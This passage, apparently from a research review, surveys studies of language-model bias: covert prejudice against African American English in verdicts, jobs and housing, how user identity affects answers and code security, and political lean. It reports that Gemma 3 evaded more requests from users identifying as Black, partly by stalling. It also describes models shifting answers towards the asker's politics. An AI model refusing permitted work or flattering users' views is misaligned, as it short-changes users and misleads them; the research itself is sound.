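A positive score means the model links the trait more strongly with AAE. In an invented example, "lazy" has a probability of 0.6 percent after an AAE text and 0.5 percent after its translation. The ratio is 1.2, and its natural logarithm is about 0.18. Logarithms let opposite changes cancel, because a pair in which AAE doubles the probability contributes +0.69 and one in which AAE halves it contributes −0.69.

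The score is a ratio, so it cancels out a model's general tendency to use a word and doesn't show how likely the word was. A trait whose probability rises from one in a million to two in a million scores the same as one whose probability rises from 10 to 20 percent. A high score for "lazy" therefore shows an association, but the model might still never call the writer lazy.

Hofmann and colleagues also ran a version with 2,000 unrelated tweets. This is closer to real life, since people who write differently also tend to write about different things, but it can't separate the effect of dialect from that of topic. Most of their results average the two versions.

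### Traits

The study covers twelve models, all now old. Ten are versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which OpenAI, Facebook and Google released in 2019 without training them on human feedback. The other two, a GPT-3.5 model from 2022 and a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, were trained on human feedback.

In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the five traits most strongly linked to AAE were "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". In GPT-4 they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". To measure overt bias, the researchers removed the tweets and used prompts such as "A person who is black tends to be". GPT-4's top five traits became "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

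In 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012, psychologists asked Americans to pick the five adjectives that best described African Americans. The models' covert associations agreed most with the answers from 1933 and least with those from 2012, and they were less favourable than the answers from any of the four years. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' stereotypes are more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people. That comparison is loose, because the people in the surveys reacted to the name of a group, while the models reacted to tweets. The models' ranking also shows which traits AAE made more likely, and these may not be the most likely traits overall. The contrast between covert and overt results within the same model is better evidence.

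### Jobs, verdicts and sentences

The researchers next replaced the traits with 84 occupations. The models linked AAE most strongly with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with psychologist, professor and economist. Occupations more strongly linked to AAE tended to have lower prestige, and the strength of the link accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in prestige. In GPT-3.5, however, the relationship was weak and not statistically significant, and the researchers could not run this test on GPT-4 because OpenAI limited access to its probabilities. The prestige finding therefore comes mostly from models from 2019.

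In the first courtroom experiment, the researchers told each model that a person faced an unspecified criminal charge, gave one tweet as the person's only statement, and compared the probabilities of "convicted" and "acquitted". In the second, the person had committed first-degree murder, and the choice was between "life" and "death". In a third experiment, the models judged whether the writer's IQ was high or low. A model may favour one word whatever the tweet contains, so the researchers adjusted each word's probability by its value in a prompt without a tweet. They counted the word with the higher adjusted probability as the model's decision.

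The table gives the percentage of unfavourable decisions, first for AAE and then for standard English.

| Model | Released | Convicted | Sentenced to death | Low IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 67.3 / 63.6 | 39.4 / 29.2 | 58.7 / 53.7 |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | 72.7 / 60.9 | 33.4 / 30.0 | 72.1 / 60.4 |
| T5 | 2019 | no result | 13.1 / 13.0 | 72.8 / 67.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 52.5 / 34.5 | 41.0 / 30.2 | 36.7 / 16.1 |
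| GPT-4 | 2023 | 49.8 / 35.3 | 10.5 / 6.2 | 94.5 / 83.0 |
| All | | 68.7 / 62.1 | 27.7 / 22.8 | 67.0 / 60.3 |

The overall gaps are 6.6 points for convictions and 4.9 points for death sentences. The two newest models have the widest conviction gaps, at 18 points for GPT-3.5 and 14.5 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5's gap is about 0.36 standard deviations, nearly twice the largest gap by name in the audit of Texas teaching applications. Three competing companies built these models, and the gap disadvantages AAE writers in each company's models, which suggests that it comes from the text all the models were trained on.

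Some models didn't follow the average pattern. The smaller version of RoBERTa sentenced AAE writers to death less often than standard English writers (24.6 against 28.8 percent), and so did one of the smaller versions of T5 (11.1 against 16.5 percent). The gap in death sentences was 3.0 points with translated pairs and 8.5 points with unrelated tweets, so part of the average gap may come from what people wrote about. For convictions, however, the gap was larger with translated pairs (8.5 points) than with unrelated tweets (2.7 points).

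The tweets had nothing to do with any crime, so a slight association with the dialect could decide the verdict. A real case file would give a model other evidence, and the gap between dialects might well be smaller.

### Larger models and human feedback

To compare models, Hofmann and colleagues took the average score of the traits that Americans ascribed to Black people in 1933 and subtracted the average score of all the other traits. GPT-3.5 scored 0.187, which means that AAE makes the stereotyped traits about a fifth more likely relative to the rest.

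Covert bias tended to be stronger in larger models. It rose from 0.005 in the smallest version of T5 to 0.113 in the largest, and from 0.118 to 0.166 between the two sizes of RoBERTa. GPT-3.5, by far the largest model in the comparison, had the highest value. Overt bias tended to be lower in larger models. It fell from 0.088 to −0.091 in T5 and was −0.119 in GPT-3.5. A negative value means that the model links Black people less strongly with the stereotyped traits than with the other traits.

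The trend is less regular than this summary suggests. The largest GPT-2 is about thirteen times the size of the smallest, but their covert values are nearly the same (0.089 and 0.087), as are their overt values (0.041 and 0.044). GPT-3.5, unlike the smaller models, was also trained with human feedback. Its predecessor GPT-3 was similar in size but lacked that training, and its overt value was 0.135, higher than that of any smaller model. Human feedback is therefore a more likely reason than size for GPT-3.5's low overt bias.

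Human feedback did not detectably change covert bias in the same two models. It was 0.153 in GPT-3 and 0.187 in GPT-3.5, a difference that chance could explain. The gap between overt and covert bias widened because overt bias decreased. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter and test for open racism but have no comparable check for prejudice against a dialect.

### Whether the effect grows with the dialect

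A bias that grows as dialect features accumulate is more likely to come from a learned association than from a backdoor keyed to exact words. Hofmann and colleagues used a program to insert AAE grammar into standard English sentences of 10 to 15 words, then compared 100 sentences that had one AAE feature with 100 that had at least three. The average strength of the stereotype rose from 0.029 with one feature to 0.069 with three or more. In GPT-3.5, it rose from 0.072 to 0.174.

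A single dialect feature already had an effect, and adding more increased the effect roughly in proportion. Two levels are too few to trace the exact curve, and GPT-3.5 was the newest model tested, but nothing in the result suggests that the effect appears abruptly once a text has enough features.

The effect also didn't depend on any one word. In a test of eight features in short phrases, all eight evoked the stereotypes on average. Habitual "be" had the strongest effect, at 0.111, followed by "finna", which means "about to", at 0.070. Dropping the verb ending, as in "she sing", had the weakest effect, at 0.013.

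### Newer models as judges

Several studies from 2026 repeat parts of this work on more recent models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to test Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, all released in 2024. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and incoherence. One condition presented the tweets one at a time, and the other presented both versions together.

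When the models rated tweets one at a time, all three gave the AAE version worse ratings. The effect for articulation was among the largest, at 0.59 to 0.69 in every model, and the effect for determination was the smallest, at below 0.2. Each effect is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, so it is not on the same scale as the standardised effects for names. For example, if a model's ratings of the two versions had a correlation of 0.8, an effect of 0.6 would be about 0.38 on the scale used for names.

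Showing both versions of a text together enlarged most of the gaps. In DeepSeek-V3 the effects grew by about 52 percent on average, but other versions of Llama did not consistently show an increase. The gaps probably grew because the two texts differ in little except the cue, as in forced choices between two applicants. Employers do compare applicants side by side, but real applicants also differ in qualifications, which would probably weaken the effect.

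Kondapally and colleagues then trained Llama to give both versions the same score. When it rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for about half the traits and widened for others.

The most recent commercial model in this group is Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in October 2025. In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) gave it 15 pairs of sentences, one in standard English and one in AAE, and asked it to choose three adjectives for each writer from a fixed list. It chose "intelligent" for 14 of the standard English sentences and 7 of the AAE ones, and "lazy" for 3 of the standard English sentences and 10 of the AAE ones. Asked to guess whether each writer was a janitor or a software engineer, it chose janitor for 8 of the standard English sentences and 14 of the AAE ones. Llama 3.2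 and Phi-4 Mini showed weak or no disparities in the choice of job.

Fifteen pairs is a small sample, and some pairs differ in tone as well as dialect. For instance, "I am exhausted after working all day" became "I be tired as hell after workin all day". But the model wrote these answers out, so the stereotypes are not confined to hidden probabilities.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, applied matched guise probing to housing decisions by language models. They describe earlier telephone experiments in which human landlords in mostly White areas gave fewer appointments to callers who spoke AAE. They gave ten openly available models 260 statements, each written in standard English, AAE and two Nigerian varieties. They asked the models to assess the writer as a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate, and compared the probabilities the models assigned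 to adjectives such as "reliable" and "risky". All ten models linked AAE with more negative adjectives than they did standard English.

### Newer models as assistants

An AAE speaker who uses a model directly may face a different problem. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether six openly available models keep to the dialect of the text they are continuing. The researchers split real AAE tweets into an opening and a continuation and paired each with a standard English version. For example, after the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes", the model had to choose between "Imma stay in my room" and "I'm going to stay in my room".

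All six models assigned a higher probability to standard English continuations, even after AAE openings. When asked directly which continuation was better, the models gave more mixed answers. After an AAE opening, Phi-4 chose standard English 59.9 percent of the time, a smaller distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 was close to even, and Gemma 3 chose AAE 63.4 percent of the time. But on a separate part of the same collection, Gemma 3 chose AAE only 42.9 percent of the time, so it is not a reliable exception.

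Despite its title, the study measured which of two continuations the models preferred, not how much they changed a user's text when asked to edit it. We would also expect a model to prefer standard English if AAE is scarce in its training data, whatever it associates with AAE speakers.

In a second test, the models classified the mood of tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Among tweets that a model labelled the same way in two AAE versions, 13 to 48 percent received a different label in standard English, depending on the model. The rates were highest for Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-R1, but these models also often changed their label between two AAE versions of a tweet, so part of their rate is probably general instability. The other four models had rates of 13 to 21 percent.

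In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared AAE with an openly stated identity. They asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. The user either introduced himself as a White, Black or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive, or gave no profile and wrote the instruction in standard English, AAE or Singapore English. The instruction was a single invented line, and no other part of the prompt was in dialect.

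Qwen never refused. Gemma failed to complete 1,743 of about 13,200 requests. It cited a rule in 38 of these cases and evaded the task in the rest, for example by requesting the full prompt. It evaded 630 of about 2,200 requests from the user who said he was Black, and 116 when the instruction was in AAE. Haq and Saldías conclude that users get better results by sounding like members of a group than by saying they belong to it, and that dialect weakens a model's safety behaviour.

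A simpler reading of the researchers' counts is that most of the increase in evasions came with adding any profile at all. The plain standard English instruction led to 95 evasions, or 4 percent of requests, so AAE gave no advantage over it. By subtraction, the White and Singaporean profiles together account for 848, or about 19 percent of their requests. The researchers estimate that changing the profile from White to Black raised the refusal rate by 7.5 percentage points, which is still a sizeable gap for a change of one word.

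### Whether covert bias exceeds overt bias

Hofmann and colleagues found that covert bias was stronger than overt bias. Kondapally and colleagues report that naming the dialect makes the bias worse. They present this as contrary to the earlier result, although the two studies measured different things.

| | Hofmann and colleagues | Kondapally and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Covert cue | An AAE tweet | An AAE tweet |
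| Overt cue | The word "black", without a tweet | An AAE tweet with a label naming its dialect |
| What the model judges | The person | The content of the tweet |
| Measure | Probability of a trait word | Rating from 1 to 5 |
| Presentation | One text at a time | One text at a time, or both together |

The difference between the overt conditions matters most. Hofmann and colleagues replaced the dialect with the name of a racial group, and post-training has taught models to describe such groups positively. Kondapally and colleagues kept the dialect and added a label, so any effect of the AAE tweet was still present in their overt condition. Their label also named a way of writing, and post-training may do much less to prevent negative judgements of a way of writing than of a race.

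The choice of traits may also contribute. Some of the largest gaps in the 2026 study concern articulation and incoherence, and a model could treat standard English as part of being articulate. Neither trait was among the 37 that Hofmann and colleagues used.

The results for tweets rated one at a time, the condition closest to the original study, fit this explanation. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B showed less bias in this condition with the label than without it, the direction Hofmann and colleagues reported. When the models saw both versions together, where the label identifies exactly how the two tweets differ, it enlarged the gaps in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini.

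Differences in method can therefore explain most of the disagreement. Covert bias is larger than overt bias when "overt" means naming a race, but overt bias can be larger when it means labelling a dialect in a direct comparison. A cleaner test would give the same models the tweet alone, the race alone, the tweet with the race, and the tweet with the dialect label, and score all four the same way.

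### Other dialects and languages

The models' prejudice against AAE is evidently a response to particular forms, not to unfamiliar text in general. Hofmann and colleagues tested this by scrambling standard English tweets, inserting, deleting and replacing letters and words at random. The scrambled tweets were much harder for the models to predict than AAE, yet the stereotypes were only half as strong, at 0.048 compared with 0.097. An invented error, "he am going", had no effect.

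The researchers also compared short stories in three dialects, using GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. AAE evoked the stereotypes at a strength of 0.029, Appalachian English at 0.015, and Indian English at 0.006, which is indistinguishable from zero. They take this as evidence that the prejudice is more than a general one against dialects. But the test measured only associations with the traits that Americans ascribed to Black people in 1933, so it would miss different prejudices that a model might have against Indian English speakers.

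Research suggests that models also treat other varieties less favourably than standard ones. According to Kondapally and colleagues, Bui and colleagues found that models associate some German dialects with more negative traits than standard German. Abdullah and Orji cite an experiment by Fleisig and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replied to messages written in ten varieties of English. Native speakers found the replies to stigmatised varieties, including Nigerian English, more stereotyping and condescending than the replies to standard ones.

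The Nigerian part of the housing study helps to separate race from prestige. Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English signal the same nationality, but many people dismiss Pidgin as broken English, while schools and institutions use the standard form. Abdullah and Orji had a language model write both versions, and two native speakers checked them. Nigerian Pidgin fared worst overall, below AAE, and the negative adjectives differed between the two dialects. Nigerian Standard English did better than American standard English when the models assessed tenants, but it did worse as the relationship became closer, from tenant to neighbour to roommate, so the same cue can help or harm a person depending on the task.

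## The user's stated identity and the quality of answers and code

Most audits of names and dialect concern the people a model evaluates. A trigger keyed to the user would instead give some users worse advice or weaker code than others. Researchers have looked for such differences in outcomes including stereotypes, accuracy, style and code security.

### How a model learns who is asking

A user's identity can reach a model even if the current request doesn't mention it. ChatGPT's Memory feature stores facts from earlier conversations and supplies them in later ones. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's study of its own models, reports that the user's name was the most common stored fact. ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15 percent of chats. Users can also write a short profile, called Custom Instructions, which the model sees in every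 conversation. Other products can add a similar description to the prompt, including details such as the user's nationality, education or experience.

### Changing only the user's name

Eloundou and colleagues took 1.1 million real requests from ChatGPT subscribers and had language models answer each one as if the user had a different name. They used only the first message of each conversation, because a different first answer could have changed what the user wrote next. They tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, and sorted the requests into 66 tasks, such as writing a story or debugging code.

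People could not have read so many answers, so the researchers used GPT-4o as a judge. They gave it a request and two answers, one written for a woman's name and one for a man's, without saying which was which. They asked whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which way round. In an earlier version they included the names, and GPT-4o labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, often even after they swapped the names.

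Some pairs match a stereotype by luck. One user asked for projects in "ECE", which ChatGPT took to mean a field of either education or engineering. If the model picks each meaning half the time whatever the name, a quarter of the pairs will give the woman education and the man engineering, and another quarter will do the reverse. The researchers therefore calculated a net rate:

net rate = share of pairs that match a harmful stereotype − share that reverse it

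In this example the net rate is 25 − 25 = 0, as it should be for a model that ignores the name. The real models did respond to the name here, but replacing the number "5" in the request with "some" made the difference between the two names disappear.

In a random sample of requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1 percent of pairs. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, it exceeded 2 percent in GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the other models stayed below 1 percent on every task. Before reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards preferred answers, the rates were roughly 3 to 12 times higher.

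Rates were about twice as high when the user's name came from Memory as when it came from Custom Instructions, though the same tasks had high rates in both cases. ChatGPT receives Custom Instructions with a note that the profile is irrelevant to 99 percent of requests, which may explain the lower rates.

Racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes, but the judge rated them less reliably. The correlation between its ratings and people's ratings was 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White names, and 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White names.

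The judge, GPT-4o, found no significant difference in the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers by gender or race, on nine criteria that included accuracy and clarity. Real requests have no answer key, so "accuracy" here is only GPT-4o's rating. The answer to the woman's name used simpler language in 52.1 percent of pairs, slightly above the 50 percent that would mean no difference. People often disagreed with the judge about which answer was simpler, so users may not notice a gap of this size.

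The study's results for names are reassuring, but a model can learn much more about a user than a name. OpenAI acknowledges that other information probably affects fairness, and that the study mainly covered English conversations and common American names. Changing the name also leaves the user's writing the same, so the test could not detect disparities by dialect or topic.

OpenAI has since turned the method into a routine test. Its system card for GPT-5.5, a safety report from April 2026, describes more than 600 conversations in which the user gives a name and then makes a request. The testers chose requests on which GPT-4o mini had shown high rates of bias, then divided the result by ten because they consider these requests about ten times harder than ordinary ones. GPT-5.1 scored 0.0128, GPT-5.2 0.00997, GPT-5.4 0.0088 and GPT-5.5 0.0112, where lower is better. The differences are too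 small to show a trend. The scores also can't be compared with the 2024 rates, because dividing by ten only roughly corrects for the choice of requests.

### Education and fluency

Schooling and fluency in English could affect how a model pitches its answers, but a first name conveys little about either. Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara studied both in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024). According to Eloundou and colleagues, each prompt combined a short profile of the user with a multiple-choice question. GPT-4 answered less accurately when the profile described someone with less education or weaker English.

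A difference in accuracy on multiple-choice questions is more serious than a difference in style, because a simpler explanation may help a reader with little schooling. This disparity also hurts disadvantaged users, whereas the hiring gaps in finished chat models mostly favoured disadvantaged groups.

This result doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding of equal quality. A profile that describes weak English is a much stronger cue than a name like Ashley, and questions with known answers can reveal errors that another model would miss when reading ordinary chats.

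Stated identity can also affect whether a model answers. In the test by Haq and Saldías, Gemma 3 evaded more requests when the user gave any profile, and the most when the user identified as Black.

### Code for eighteen developers

The right answer to a programming puzzle usually doesn't depend on who is asking. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-oss-120b on 1,055 Python puzzles, each with hidden tests. Both models attempted every puzzle 19 times, once with no information about the user and once for each of 18 invented developers. The developers varied by nationality (Brazilian, Indian or Spanish), gender (woman, man or non-binary) and years of experience (one or seven).

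The prompt described the user and didn't ask the model to play that person. Gupta and colleagues tried five ways of presenting the description and chose the one that made identity show up most in the answers. Their figures on tone are therefore probably higher than a typical product would produce.

The effect on tone was large. Gemini greeted the developer with a culturally specific greeting such as "Olá" or "Namaste" in 65 percent of its answers. Almost a third of its answers included at least four words in the developer's supposed native language, although the prompt was in English. GPT-oss-120b almost never used such greetings, but a quarter of its answers contained native-language text. It mentioned nationality in 70 percent of its reasoning records but only 17 percent of its answers, so someone who read only the answers would usually not know that the model had considered it.

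The effect on correctness was much smaller. Without a profile, Gemini solved 67.6 percent of the puzzles. It solved fewer with each of the 18 developer profiles, by 0.2 to 3.6 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues report an average drop of 1.54 points, though their figures for the individual developers average about 1.7. Only the largest drop, for a junior non-binary Indian developer, remained significant after correction for multiple tests. With that profile, Gemini failed 78 puzzles that it solved without a profile, and solved 40 that it otherwise failed.

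All 18 results are drops, but they are weaker evidence than 18 independent drops would be because they are all measured against the same single run without a profile. If that run happened to go well, every profile would look harmful. The senior Spanish man's result was only two puzzles below the neutral one, yet the published odds ratio implies that about 112 puzzles changed outcome, 55 in one direction and 57 in the other. With that many changes, chance alone would typically move a developer's result by about one point.

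The study also did not test a non-demographic profile, such as a note that the developer prefers short variable names. A difference from the neutral prompt could therefore come from the stated identity or from adding any sentence about the user. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Luz de Araujo and colleagues in which irrelevant details about a persona reduced performance by up to 30 percent.

Comparing the developers with one another avoids this problem, since all of them had a profile. The table averages the published results for each trait and shows the difference from the neutral prompt. Accuracy is in percentage points. Maintainability is an index calculated from a program's length and complexity, and a higher score means the code is easier to change.

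| Developer | Gemini accuracy | Gemini maintainability | GPT-oss-120b accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | −2.2 | −7.4 | +4.3 |
| Senior | −1.1 | −3.1 | +4.8 |
| Brazilian | −2.0 | −5.9 | +4.0 |
| Indian | −1.7 | −4.1 | +4.5 |
| Spanish | −1.2 | −5.8 | +5.2 |
| Woman | −1.6 | −5.9 | +4.8 |
| Man | −1.5 | −5.4 | +4.2 |
| Non-binary | −1.8 | −4.5 | +4.6 |

Gender changed Gemini's accuracy by about a third of a point and nationality by less than one point. Having a profile rather than none made a larger difference than either. GPT-oss-120b did better with every profile than with none, which suggests that stated identity does not lower accuracy in general. However, missing answers probably explain much of that gain.

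Maintainability changed more. The largest effect was −0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1, for code written for a junior Spanish woman, which means that the program written without a profile scores higher than hers in about three out of four random pairings. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless call the effects negligible in their abstract. Experience mattered most, and some adaptation to it may be reasonable, because a beginner may want longer code with more explanation. Gupta and colleagues suggest that explanatory code lowered the scores, and warn that native-language text could have lowered them further by adding lines. GPT-oss-120b showed no significant change in maintainability for any developer.

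### Forty security warnings

Gupta and colleagues also scanned the programs with Bandit, which looks for risky patterns in Python code. It found 40 issues in about 20,000 programs by Gemini, a rate below 0.2 percent, and all were of low severity.

These numbers are too small to compare developers. Forty issues over 19 conditions average about two per condition. Even if identity had no effect, we should expect about two conditions to have no issues and one to have five or more. If the neutral condition had two issues, a developer's programs would need ten for a significant difference, or 15 after correction for 18 comparisons. This test could easily miss a model that wrote three times as many risky programs for one group.

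The scanner found many more issues in the code by GPT-oss-120b, 916 in 16,117 programs. Eight were medium severity and none were high severity. The number of issues per condition ranged from 34 to 71, with 48 for the neutral prompt. That range is somewhat wider than chance would usually produce if the issues were independent, but they may not be, because one program can contain several. Gupta and colleagues found no systematic pattern by developer.

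The choice of tasks limits both results. Competitive programming puzzles seldom involve passwords, databases or web pages, so they give a model few opportunities to write insecure code.

### Security tasks set in different industries

Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026), in *SECDRIFT*, used tasks with more obvious security risks, such as storing passwords and loading saved data. They varied the user's industry, not the user's identity. They gave seven models nine tasks in three forms: a neutral request, the same request with an industry's vocabulary, and a fuller request set in a workplace such as a nuclear plant, a bank or an emergency call centre. The prompts covered eight industries, and the models answered each prompt five times. The researchers then checked the code with two scanners, Bandit and Semgrep.

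The scanners flagged 14.0 percent of programs from neutral requests, 13.2 percent of those from requests that added only industry vocabulary, and 11.4 percent of those from requests with the full setting. None of the differences was significant. The comparison between the first two groups is the fairest, because adding the full setting often changed the task. For example, one task required a single function in the neutral version and two in the full version.

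Among the fuller requests, the rate ranged from 9.4 percent for emergency services to 13.5 percent for nuclear power. No industry differed significantly from the neutral requests, though the test could reliably detect only gaps of about nine percentage points or more. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran also tried online shopping and online education, which are not critical infrastructure, and got a similar rate of 10.5 percent.

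The researchers conclude that the choice of model matters more reliably than the industry. The five models that answered every request had overall rates between 11.6 and 16.1 percent. The researchers describe these differences as consistent across conditions, but their counts for each type of request do not fully support this.

| Model | Neutral request | Industry vocabulary | Full industry setting | All requests |
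|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.3% | 12.5% | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 13.3% | 11.1% | 12.2% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.1% | 12.2% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.6% | 13.9% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.0% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 16.1% |

Gemma has the highest overall rate, but with the full industry setting it ties for the lowest. Its rate halves between two versions of the same tasks, a change of more than ten points that is unrelated to the user's identity. Only Llama 3.3 has a fairly high rate throughout.

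The overall rates also depend heavily on one task, because 410 of the 515 flagged programs were flagged for loading saved data in an unsafe way. Six of the nine tasks produced no flags. However, when the researchers examined 90 programs from those six tasks, they found 24 with vulnerabilities that both scanners had missed, including 14 of the 15 programs that displayed a user's profile on a web page.

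### How empty answers distort a rate

DeepSeek-R1 returned nothing for 438 of its 765 requests. Of the 327 programs it did return, 6 were flagged, a rate of 1.8 percent. This was by far the lowest rate in the comparison, but with so many responses missing, it is weak evidence against the security company CrowdStrike's claim about politically sensitive words, which centres on this model.

Leaving out empty answers does no harm if they are spread evenly over the tasks, but it distorts the rate of insecure code if a model is more likely to return nothing on the risky ones. For example, a model might receive 100 risky requests and 100 safe ones, and write insecure code for half of the risky requests and none of the safe ones. If it answers everything, its rate is 50 out of 200, or 25 percent. If it leaves 80 of the risky requests blank, it writes about 10 insecure programs out of 120, and its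 rate falls to 8 percent even though the code it writes is no safer.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote only ten programs for the neutral requests, and the published counts show that none was for the only three tasks on which the scanners flagged any model's code. Its rate of flagged code on neutral requests was therefore certain to be zero, however well it codes. Across all 765 requests, its true rate could be anywhere from 0.8 percent, if every missing program would have passed the scanners, to 58 percent, if every one would have failed.

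Counting empty answers as failures causes the opposite problem and probably explains much of GPT-oss-120b's apparent improvement with a profile in the study by Gupta and colleagues. The model failed to finish 275 answers without a profile and an average of about 203 with one. The published accuracy rates match a calculation over all 1,055 puzzles, so the study appears to have counted missing answers as wrong. Among finished answers, accuracy was about 50 percent without a profile and 51 percent with one, which reduces the gain from about 4.5 points to one or two. This comparison is also imperfect, because most of the missing answers were for hard puzzles.

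A technical cause seems more likely for DeepSeek-R1's blank replies than abstention, which is how Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran describe them. Their study limited each reply to 2,048 tokens (fragments of words), and DeepSeek-R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers. GPT-oss-120b, which also reasons first, returned nothing for any of the 765 requests. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, the same model answered most puzzles with limits of 16,384 to 64,000 tokens, though many of its replies still broke off during the reasoning.

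An audit that compares groups of users needs to report how many answers each group received. If a model ran out of space and returned blank answers more often for one group, leaving them out could make that group's code look safer, while counting them as failures would make it look worse.

### Which outcomes depend most on identity

Tone changes most with the user's identity. Given a profile, a model may add a greeting or a few lines of Portuguese to most answers, and some users may welcome this. Refusals can also change, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one model, Gemma 3.

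Accuracy varies less in the studies that compare groups directly. In Gemini's code, differences by gender and nationality were below one point and could be due to chance. Education and fluency seem to matter more, because GPT-4 answered questions with known answers less accurately when users were described as less educated or less fluent.

Researchers have hardly measured how the security of code depends on the user, although it is the outcome closest to the claim about DeepSeek-R1. Gupta and colleagues varied identity, but their puzzles carried few security risks. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran used risky tasks without varying identity. Neither study varied the user's politics.

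An experiment combining the two designs would be of manageable size. If scanners flag about 13 percent of a model's programs, roughly 820 independent programs for each of two groups would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 18 percent. Comparing more groups or testing a model that often returns nothing would require more programs.

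## Political lean, and how answers shift with the asker's politics

Research on politics in language models relies mostly on opinion questions. Some studies measure a model's political lean, and others measure *accommodation*, which is how much its answers shift towards what the asker seems to believe or want. Many researchers call this sycophancy.

Suppose two models both give the Democratic answer to 75 of 100 policy questions when they know nothing about the user. The first gives the same answers to everybody, while the second gives 90 Democratic answers to a user who says she is a progressive and 30 to a user who says he is a conservative. Only the second has a disparity between users, but an audit that never mentions the user's politics would give both models the same score.

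### The Political Compass Test

Many audits use the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 statements such as "The rich are too highly taxed". For each, the respondent picks one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The website then returns two scores between −10 and +10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Language models usually score as left and libertarian.

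The website doesn't publish its scoring formula. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers and working out which weights would produce the returned scores. Only 18 statements count towards the economic score, while 43 count towards the social score and one counts towards neither. Each economic statement carries more than twice the weight of a social one, which makes the economic score noisier. Random answers would give economic scores with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a model that ignored the statements would score at least two points left of centre about one time in six.

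A model's habit of choosing answers by their position can also look like an ideology. If it always picks the first option and that option is "strongly disagree", it scores zero on the economic axis and 4.36 points towards authoritarian on the social axis.

To average out such effects, Debevc and colleagues tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 300 configurations each, at three levels of numerical precision. The configurations combined 14 languages with different instructions, answer labels and orders of the options. Most models still leaned left and libertarian on average, which matches the usual finding. But changing the language alone often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, compared with an average economic score of −2.73 for Gemma 3 12B. The wording of the instruction and the format of the answers also affected scores.

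Scores near zero are hard to interpret because random answers also produce them. The smallest Gemma model scored near the centre, but half of its answers leaned left-libertarian and half leaned the other way, as random answers would. In the largest Gemma model, about 70 percent leaned left-libertarian. The small model's central score reflects a failure to respond to what the statements say, and larger models' reported tendency to lean further left may be partly because their answers do depend on the statements.

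The score also combines the direction of an answer with its strength, so a model can move towards the centre of the compass while still giving left-leaning answers to most questions. When Debevc and colleagues told the largest Gemma model to answer as a centrist, its share of "strongly" answers on economic statements fell from 61 to 21 percent, but the share pointing left fell only from 71 to 64 percent. The centre is arbitrary, because the quiz dates from 2001 and its zero point need not match the average voter in any country.

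### Voters and parties as a yardstick

Survey data offer a less arbitrary comparison. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) measures how far each model's answers were from those of Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning Americans. It uses 1,540 questions that both groups answered in the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel between 2017 and 2021.

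Their measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the answer scale that separates two sets of answers. Where the model gives a single answer, it reduces to

distance = Σ (share of the group choosing an option × steps from that option to the model's answer) ÷ (number of options − 1).

Dividing by the number of options minus one puts every question on a scale from 0 to 1. In an invented example, 40 percent of Democrats strongly favour a policy, 35 percent favour it, 15 percent oppose it and 10 percent strongly oppose it. Among Republicans, the figures are 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent.

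| Model's answer | Distance to Democrats | Distance to Republicans | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly favour | 0.32 | 0.67 | Democrats |
| Favour | 0.25 | 0.40 | Democrats |
| Oppose | 0.42 | 0.27 | Republicans |
| Strongly oppose | 0.68 | 0.33 | Republicans |

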